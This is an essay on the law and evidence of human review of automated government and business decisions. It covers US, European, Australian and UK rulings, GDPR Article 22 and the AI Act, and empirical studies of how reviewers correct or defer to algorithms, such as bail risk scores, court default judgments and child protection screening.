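The US Constitution does not mention human review, but it forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what process is due. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed what he stood to lose against the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. It also considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake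 and how much another safeguard would help. The Court ruled against him, partly because disability decisions rested largely on doctors' written reports and he could have a full hearing later.

Under this test, the case for human review depends on how accurate the program is. Suppose a program stops 10,000 people's benefits a year and is wrong about 500 of them. Having an official check every case first costs $500,000 and catches 300 of the errors. If each wrongful loss does $3,000 of harm, the checks prevent $900,000 of harm, which is more than they cost. If a better program makes only 100 errors and the official catches 60, the same checks prevent only $180,000 of harm, which is less than they cost. Courts do not calculate this literally, but they reason the same way, and this reasoning gives no weight to being heard by a person for its own sake.

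American courts have put other limits on automated scores. In 2017, a federal court in Texas let Houston's teachers pursue a due process claim over a program that rated their teaching, because its owner kept the method secret and they could not check their scores. A human reviewer without access to the method could not have checked the scores either. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. The judge must also give other reasons that would independently support the sentence. This requires more than signing off on the score, though a judge already swayed by it can usually find such reasons.

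France has a more direct rule. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council, which decides whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld a law allowing public authorities to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. It did so because of the law's safeguards. For example, an authority cannot rely on the algorithm alone to decide an appeal made to it. The Council added that the authority must understand the program and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the program treated their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

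This does not rule out machine learning. An authority could train and test a model, then freeze it so that it no longer changes by itself. The authority would still have to explain the model's decisions in detail, which may be harder. The French rule is also one of the few that bear directly on value drift, because it requires someone with authority to approve each change to the program. It does not require anyone to look at a particular case until the person affected appeals.

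Under Australia's constitution, only courts can decide conclusively what a federal statute means, and parliament cannot take away the High Court's power to correct officials who exceed their authority. An agency can encode its own reading of a statute, but a court that hears a challenge owes that reading no deference. Few cases reach a court, however, and these protections do not entitle anyone to have an official consider their case in the first place.

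Another Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), concerned whether a decision requires a mind. The tax office sent Mr Pintarich a letter, which an official had produced by entering details into a computer template. The letter appeared to say that the office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid it by a certain date. He paid, and the office then told him that it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest. Two of the three federal judges agreed with the office. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had not gone through that process, so the letter was not a decision.

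The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions. His dissent seems the better view of automated letters. The majority's test requires human thought, but it let the agency avoid being bound by its own letter and left the taxpayer who had relied on that letter with nothing. If the test applied to Conticelli's restaurant owner, she might be told that the page refusing her money was not a decision, so she had nothing to appeal. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. That gives people something to challenge, but it attributes a judgment to an official who never made one.

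In Italy the limits came from the administrative courts. After a school reform in 2015, an algorithm assigned teachers to posts and sent some of them far from home even though closer posts were free. A court in Rome held that a program could never replace an official's judgment. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, took a more favourable view in 2019, and Conticelli notes that Italian courts now consider automation consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration. The Council of State required that people be able to understand the algorithm, that an official be able to check and correct its result, and that it not discriminate. Catalonia and Andalusia, like Germany, restrict full automation to decisions that involve no discretion.

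### The European ban on solely automated decisions

A 1978 French law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The European Union later extended the idea, which is now Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

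Regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Article 22 therefore gives a human reviewer two different jobs. Before the decision, a person's involvement can take it outside the ban, but according to guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, that involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". After a lawful automated decision, a person has to review it only if somebody asks, and many people won't. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch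 residents did not know they had this right.

The word "solely" could have let two organisations avoid the ban by splitting a decision between them. A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA had given it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The lender could not tell the woman how SCHUFA had calculated her score because it did not know. Without the ruling, SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her because it would not have counted as making a decision.

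The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a score below 90, the score practically determines the decision, even if a clerk types each letter. If the bank refuses only 60 of them, somebody is probably considering other things. The ruling is valuable because it makes the law depend on how people use a score rather than on who signs the letter, but applicants do not have the records needed to prove reliance.

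A second ruling, in February 2025, helps a little with that. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that considers these a trade secret must put its claim to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

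### Uber's fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. It had investigated complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if customers' ratings were too low, and the authority found that persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. A blocked driver earned nothing through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, and said Uber has since stopped the violations.

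Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. The appeal matters because courts have annulled or are still considering close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines, according to PPC Land.

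Even if the fine survives, it will not settle how much human involvement is enough. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", which makes the case an easy one. Uber had already lost a harder case in 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its staff looked at fraud signals from its software. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. That case is closer to the kiosk applicant's situation, and the ruling put the burden on Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed.

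### The amendment that has not passed

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would turn Article 22's prohibition into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also settle a dispute over when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. At present, a company has trouble showing this if an employee could have made the decision. Under the proposal, that possibility would no longer count against automation. People could still ask for human intervention afterwards, but fewer companies would need to involve a person beforehand.

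None of this is law yet. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as a simplification of the rules. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had no position of its own four days later, and the two institutions have to agree on a text. In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* ("Planned changes to the GDPR", 2026) still described the amendments as planned. It reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the amendments would weaken employees' data protection rights. For now, companies must comply with Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

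### Britain drops the general ban

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions solely by automated means if they provide safeguards. The old restriction on such decisions still applies mainly to those using sensitive data, such as medical records. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

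The new law defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the old one did. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. However, less now depends on this definition. If an official signs a decision without reviewing it, that can make the decision unlawful in the EU, while in Britain it usually means only that the safeguards apply.

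These safeguards may also develop slowly. In the lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, observed that data protection produces little case law because people complain to the regulator first and much of the litigation goes to a tribunal that cannot set binding precedents. Sales therefore expected judicial review, in which courts check the legality of official action, to fill many of the gaps.

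### Laws that regulate the system

The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide for human review when they build a system, before anyone uses it to decide a case. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess claims for public benefits or help judges to interpret and apply the law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A separate article requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

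Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus proposed to delay it. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The delay progressed faster than the package's changes to the GDPR. In May 2026 Parliament and the governments agreed to delay Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

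Once it applies, Article 14 will cover assisted decisions, which is its main advantage over the GDPR. But it requires that a person be able to overrule the system, and an official could have that ability for years without using it. Another article of the Act may do more for people in a position like the kiosk applicant's. It lets people affected by a significant decision ask what role a high-risk system played in it, even if an official took the final step. A trading licence is probably not on the list of high-risk uses, so this article would not help the kiosk applicant herself.

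American states have been retreating from this approach. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care but still requires companies to notify people and explain adverse results, and people can still ask for a human to review those results.

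California's privacy regulator has written probably the most exact definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions by businesses apply from the same day as Colorado's new law. A business falls outside them only if the person deciding knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Unlike Article 14, which describes what the person must be able to do, this definition describes what the person has to do. It also gives businesses a reason to take review seriously, because they remain subject to the rules if the reviewer merely signs.

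### When an official relies on a recommendation

British law has a gap for people in the kiosk applicant's position. If her official gave the application some real thought, the decision was not solely automated, and Article 22C does not protect her. She may never learn that a program assessed her application, or that its assessment was wrong.

Older doctrines of public law can help. When Parliament gives a power to a particular person or body, that person or body must exercise it. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that a court might find an unlawful delegation if a computer appears to have taken the decision. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* adds that officials who defer too much to a system may be fettering their discretion, as they would by following a rigid policy. Both arguments are strong against an official who always agrees with the program, but weaker against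 one who considers each case conscientiously and still trusts a bad recommendation.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) finds a remedy for that second official in a 1970s dispute about schools. (Aziz Huq, the critic of the right to a human decision, is a different author.) The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had planned to abolish its selective grammar schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep them, which meant selecting pupils in a hurry. The education minister thought this could not work, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to return to the old plan. He had the power to do so only if the council was acting unreasonably.

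The minister lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The duty to take those steps is now called the *Tameside* duty to inquire. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

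Samiul Huq applies the duty to AI in roughly these steps:

1. An official must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a rational decision.
2. If the official relies heavily on a program's recommendation, the quality of the decision depends on the quality of the program.
3. Whether the program is suitable and reliable is then part of the information the official needs.
4. An authority that has not looked into this may therefore have acted unlawfully, even if an official read the file.

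Suppose the kiosk program predicts too few customers. Its developers trained it on data from shopping streets, but the woman wants to open outside a hospital, where visitors arrive all day, so the prediction might mean very little. An official who didn't ask about the training data could study the whole file carefully and still miss this. The duty is useful because it applies to that official too, without anyone having to show that the human involvement was a sham.

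The duty to gather relevant information is weak because courts enforce it lightly. In a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court explained that authorities mainly decide for themselves what to look into. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this is sufficient for AI and suggests closer scrutiny, at least where rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test can adapt, because information about a program becomes more central as the official relies on it more. The Court of Appeal has also said that the wider an official's discretion, the more it matters that the official has the relevant information. The duty should therefore be most demanding for legal standards, which leave officials the most to evaluate.

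Samiul Huq is proposing this use of the duty, not reporting a ruling, but a 2020 case about police cameras comes close to such a ruling. South Wales Police had scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. As Sales recounts, the Court of Appeal found that the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. The force lost even without proof of such bias, because it had a duty to find out. The manufacturer's wish to keep its data confidential did not persuade the court. The duty to check came from equality legislation and covers only discrimination, so a court would have to go further to require similar checks of a program's general accuracy. That would be a fairly natural step, since an inaccurate program misleads an official just as a biased one does.

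Authorities also have a practical reason to check before they buy. *AI in local decision making*, advice from the law firm Browne Jacobson, notes that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are. But an authority might satisfy *Tameside* with test results that its front-line officials never read, while they continue to sign whatever appears on the screen. The duty therefore works best together with the older rule against fettering.

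### Is a signature enough?

An official receives a program's recommendation to stop a man's housing benefit. She has the power to reject it, but she signs after twenty seconds without opening the file, as she does in nearly every case. The legal duties of human review differ in how they would apply to her signature.

| Source of the duty | Is her signature enough? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not. The involvement is a token, so the decision counts as solely automated and needs an exception |
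| UK GDPR, Article 22C | It does not avoid the safeguards, but the decision can be lawful if the man receives them |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Quite possibly, if the system's design enabled her to understand and overrule it |
| *Mathews v. Eldridge* | Only if the existing procedure is accurate enough without her, because her check adds almost nothing |
| French Constitutional Council | It does not help if the man appeals, since the authority must then look beyond the algorithm |
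| Italian Council of State | Doubtful. She could have rejected the result but did not check it |
| *Pintarich* | Probably. She reached a conclusion, however quickly |
| *Tameside* | Only if the authority had good grounds for relying on the program |

The GDPR's test of meaningful involvement, California's definition, and the Wisconsin court's demand for independent reasons do the most to protect a person's judgment. *Tameside* protects only the information needed for that judgment. *Pintarich* requires little more than that a human mind be involved, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires someone equipped to intervene. The remaining duties mostly protect other things, such as accuracy or the chance to appeal.

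The more demanding duties are also the hardest to enforce. The man whose benefit was stopped does not know that the official spent twenty seconds on his file. Under the GDPR, the authority must show that it complied, so a regulator can ask for the log of how long officials spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the program. In an ordinary judicial review, the man would have to raise the point himself, but the official's name at the bottom of his letter gives him little reason to suspect that the review was cursory.

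## Do human reviewers correct automated decisions in practice?

An official who signs everything at least leaves a program's correct decisions alone. One who reads the files may not, as Aziz Huq objected. Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the program is wrong (e), what share of its errors the reviewer catches (c), and what share of its correct decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses (r). The gain in accuracy is:

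ec − (1 − e)r

Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors but wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions. The reviewer therefore fixes 200 of the 500 wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 285 of the 9,500 correct ones. Overall, review adds 85 errors, raising the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

The reviewer would have to be at least 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one to avoid lowering this program's accuracy. If the program were wrong 20% of the time, a ratio of four would be enough, and the same reviewer would raise accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. A reviewer can therefore improve accuracy when a program makes many errors but reduce it when the program makes few.

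The formula gives all errors equal weight. If leaving a wrong decision in place is twice as bad as overturning a correct one, the first term counts double and the reviewer in the example does more good than harm.

### Why reviewers go wrong

Automation bias lowers c, because people overlook problems the machine did not flag and follow its advice despite evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

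Whether reviewers correct automated decisions depends largely on how much attention they can spare. An official with forty files to review in one afternoon has to skip something, and checking a recommendation that is usually right is an obvious thing to skip. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their minds are already busy.

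Time pressure may also make mistakes worse without making them more common. In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25%. In 29 of these, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake, but in the other 38 they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They made this kind of mistake about as often with time pressure as without it, in roughly 7% of assessments, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

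Reviewers can also trust a machine too little, which raises r. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were no readier to take correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious therefore isn't enough. A reviewer who overrules the program more often will usually catch more errors but also spoil more correct decisions. If the reviewer in the first example doubled c to 80% but r rose to 9%, the loss would grow from 0.85 points to 4.55. The reviewer has to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received an AI's recommendation were no better at this than people who received AI help without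 a recommendation, but the recommendation changed how much evidence they wanted before deciding.

The quality of the program can affect the reviewer too. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they used a better one. Researchers call this "falling asleep at the wheel". If this is common, c falls as e falls, and reviewers are least likely to notice the errors that remain in a good program.

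People also defer selectively, accepting advice that fits what they already believe. A benefits officer who distrusts foreign claimants may quickly accept the program's refusals but scrutinize its approvals. The officer would look like an active reviewer in the agency's statistics, but would miss errors caused by any bias they share with the program.

### Green's review of oversight policies

Lawmakers relied on human oversight for years before anyone systematically compared their policies with this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen required that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for human input to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people could not reliably do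 what any of these policies required.

Police in London who used live facial recognition deferred to it too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode automated recommendations to release people before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

The usual remedies did not work well either. Explanations could make people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Drawing on an old observation about automation, Green explained that reviewing an algorithm's predictions is hard because an agency buys the algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge it.

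Green found a similar contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling that let judges consider a risk score but required independent reasons for the sentence. If a score may only support sentences that judges would have imposed anyway, it can't improve any of them. This argument slightly overstates the problem, since a surprising score could prompt a judge to reread the file, and the judge might then find a good independent reason for a different sentence. But the criticism is fair, because the court had praised the scores for improving decisions.

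Green also worried that oversight rules make poor algorithms look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

In 2022 much of the evidence came from laboratory experiments, often with lay people. Field trials have since studied working judges and social workers, and their results are more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests.

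### Judges with risk scores

After an arrest, an American judge often decides whether to release the person until trial or require cash bail first. Many courts give the judge a score called the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

Researchers can't observe whether a defendant who had to post bail would have offended if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, addressed this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance decided whether the judge saw the risk score. Both groups should include the same share of defendants who wouldn't offend if released without bail. If the judge releases five more of these people per hundred defendants when the score is available, the judge must be demanding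 bail from five fewer of them, so researchers can calculate the difference in unnecessary bail demands without knowing how many such people there are.

The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not have the score, and in about 25% when the judge did. Using the score alone would have led to more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved without it. Using a language model of the time would also have led to more errors. The judge's review of the score was therefore a success by the formula, even though having the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

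In a larger trial in Utah, judges working from paper files, without a hearing, were much harsher than the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when judges could not see the score, they demanded bail in 52.7% of cases although it would have recommended release. When they could see it, this fell to 46.1%. The score therefore had some influence, but judges who saw it still went against it in about half of all cases.

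Imai and colleagues show that whether this influence improved the decisions depends on what one values. The more weight someone gives to the burden of bail on defendants, the better the decisions made with the score look, because they were more lenient. Someone who cares mostly about preventing crime may reach a different conclusion from the same data.

A risk score also doesn't show how much bail would reduce the risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Bail would cut the risk to 5% for one of them, perhaps because he would not want to lose the money, but would leave it at 20% for the other. A judge has a much better reason to demand bail from the first, even though their scores are the same. A judge who treats them differently may look inconsistent to a researcher who sees only the score.

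Automation bias does not seem to be the main problem among judges. In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk scores and found at most modest effects on decisions, frequent overrides and no evidence of over-reliance. The scores' influence may also fade. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then gradually returned to their previous habits.

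Some judges improve on the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which those who outperformed it paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and to charges of violence against adults. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial. Both groups used information the algorithm lacked, but only the better-performing judges chose information that mattered. Because the sample was small, the finding is a reason to study individual reviewers, not a basis for choosing them.

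These trials may understate or overstate how much judges would respond in ordinary use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's responsiveness can depend on the experiment's design. For instance, a judge who sees the score in half the cases might learn its patterns and apply them to the other half, which would hide part of the score's effect.

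### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Courts now use other tools besides risk scores. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% had used one for legal research. A study at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, tested how well people review a language model's work on real court files.

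When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the court can give the company a default judgment, which may let it take money from the person's wages. At the court studied in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. The others don't point out when the debt is too old or the amount is wrong, so the court's staff have to check. They receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, checking over a dozen legal requirements. The average file in the study was about 55 pages long.

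Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. Three trained law students checked each case, and the researchers took the majority view. They found that 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have required the company to amend its papers first. The court rejected none of the 92 requests that the researchers had sampled before knowing the outcome, though six had a defect that should have barred judgment.

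The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it searches the file for relevant passages and confirms that the quotations appear there before recommending whether to treat the requirement as satisfied. The reviewer can click a citation to see the original page.

For the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews included the assistant's recommendations. In those reviews, students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a rise of 5.3 percentage points, and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students had to find the answer in many pages of evidence. For example, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors when judging whether the file supported the balance claimed.

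The effect on defective requests was less even:

| What the defect should lead to | Reviews with such a defect (of 204) | Defects found, without and with AI | Valid requests wrongly rejected, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 18%, 9% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61%, 94% | 7%, 9% |
| Amended papers first | 44 | 86%, 89% | 31%, 18% |

In the first row, students with the assistant found nine major defects instead of eight. The fall in wrongful rejections is better evidence that the assistant helped. But approving every request would have been more accurate than either group's review. It would have been right about major defects in 193 of 204 reviews, or 95%, compared with 81% for the unaided students and 90% for those with the assistant. The aided students found nine major defects but wrongly rejected about 17 valid requests, so their review was worthwhile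 only if a wrongful judgment is at least about twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. That seems easy to accept, since a company can usually try again, while a debtor may lose part of every pay cheque. For the unaided students' review to be worthwhile, a wrongful judgment would have to be more than four times as bad.

In the same trial, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements, and the students using it about 94%. Worledge and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some where unaided students were right. The assistant alone did slightly better than the students using it at judging whether the company had asked for more than it had in its original complaint.

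These results are more encouraging than those Green reviewed, perhaps because of the citations. An explanation can persuade reviewers without giving them anything to check, whereas a link to page 2 of the complaint lets them see within seconds whether the date is there. Citations help when checking an answer is faster than finding it. They would help less with a question like whether a landlord's efforts were reasonable, because a reviewer would still have to decide that after reading every cited page.

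The students were new to the work, had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and used a checklist that the court does not normally provide. Even without AI, they found most of the major defects, while the court had rejected none of the defective requests in its sample. Some of that difference comes from the students' readiness to reject requests, but the extra time and the checklist may have mattered at least as much as the AI assistant. The researchers and the court are planning a year-long study, which should show whether staff keep clicking on the citations once they are used to the tool.

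### Reviewers who correct for values

The Los Angeles students looked for factual and legal errors, such as a missing date or an expired claim. The bail studies counted missed court dates and new arrests. Neither kind of study can show whether a reviewer would notice a decision that is correct on the facts and the wording of the law but defeats the law's purpose.

Counting such corrections requires agreement on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that under Article 14, human overseers are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The developer of a hiring system may have chosen a statistical measure of fairness, but European discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition. It is hard to prove that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer if nobody can say what the right decision was.

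One experiment avoided part of this problem by making the AI's bias explicit. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. Others had advice from an AI that ignored both, and a third group had no AI. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

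The professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants could still defer selectively, adjusting its advice to suit their own preferences, and both Italians and Germans tended to favour their compatriots.

Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and the biased AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85% for loans). Someone who rejected the biased AI's advice to be fair could therefore lose money, and the decision would count as a wrongful reversal under the formula. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on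 discrimination* (2025) recommends providing it.

The most hopeful evidence comes from child protection. In the United States, social workers decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 children in one county, where teams of about five workers discussed each report. For some families, the team could use or ignore a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to end up in foster care.

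Giving workers access to the algorithm's score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, without increasing the number of investigations. The workers did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores; their notes suggest they spent more time on family structure and on what had changed since earlier reports. The agency had deliberately limited the algorithm to the family's history, leaving out the current allegation, so the workers knew they had something to add.

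Grimon and Mills estimate that an algorithm deciding alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without a score did, with no sign that this would have protected those children better. The workers curbed this tendency, and the score seems to have made them less likely to investigate Black children at low risk, though only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

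Grimon and Mills think that the workers' concern for equality probably played a part. This is plausible, but the workers also had facts that the algorithm lacked. If they left a poor family alone because the caller's story was weak, they were correcting a factual error, and the more equal result was a side effect. The trial can't show whether they did this or decided that poor families already face too much surveillance. Manchanda and colleagues suggest that individual judgment is most valuable where the data lack morally relevant information. In such cases, reviewers will often correct both the facts and the values behind a decision.

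Reviewers' values can also make decisions worse. In a Virginia sentencing study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, judges' departures from the algorithm's advice depended on the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. The first three factors were associated with more lenient sentences, which might reflect a view about who deserves another chance, but race was associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. A rule that encouraged judges to override the algorithm more often could have increased both the leniency and the racial disparity.

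A better test would give reviewers pairs of cases in which the program refused a grant by correctly applying the wording of a rule. In one case, the applicant's sister sent money once for a funeral. In the other, the sister sends the same amount every month, so the refusal serves the rule's purpose. A reviewer who overturns both refusals is just being generous, and one who upholds both is checking only whether the program followed the wording. If a panel had first agreed on which refusal was wrong, the share of reviewers who overturn the first and uphold the second would be a rough measure of how well people correct automated decisions to reflect human values.

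## Which forms of review are proposed to keep human judgment in the law?

In most studies of reviewers, one person checks a program's output before it takes effect. Lawyers and regulators have also proposed human judgment at other points, from months before a program's launch to years after it. An invented case shows which errors each proposal could catch.

Suppose a welfare agency has overpaid Marta through no fault of hers. The statute lets the agency recover the money by reducing her later payments, unless this would cause "hardship". The agency's program counts a deduction as hardship only if it would leave someone with less than €600 a month after rent. Deducting €80 would leave Marta with €640, so the program orders the deduction. But the agency's form has no field for travel, and she spends €110 a month taking her son to hospital for dialysis, which leaves €530 for everything else.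 Suppose also that almost any judge would call this hardship, and that the program makes 40,000 such decisions a year.

| Form of review | Who reviews, and when | What the reviewer needs | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | An official, before each decision takes effect | The whole case, and power to reject the result | Accuracy and fairness in the individual case |
| Routing | An official, in place of the program, when a case turns on a standard | A chance to question the person, and power to decide | The evaluation that the statute left open |
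| Challenge | An independent reviewer, after someone objects | New evidence, and power to depart from the encoded rule | The chance to be heard, and equity |
| Public scrutiny | Outsiders, before launch and after each major change | The encoded rules, and a right to have objections answered | The statute's purpose and democratic control |
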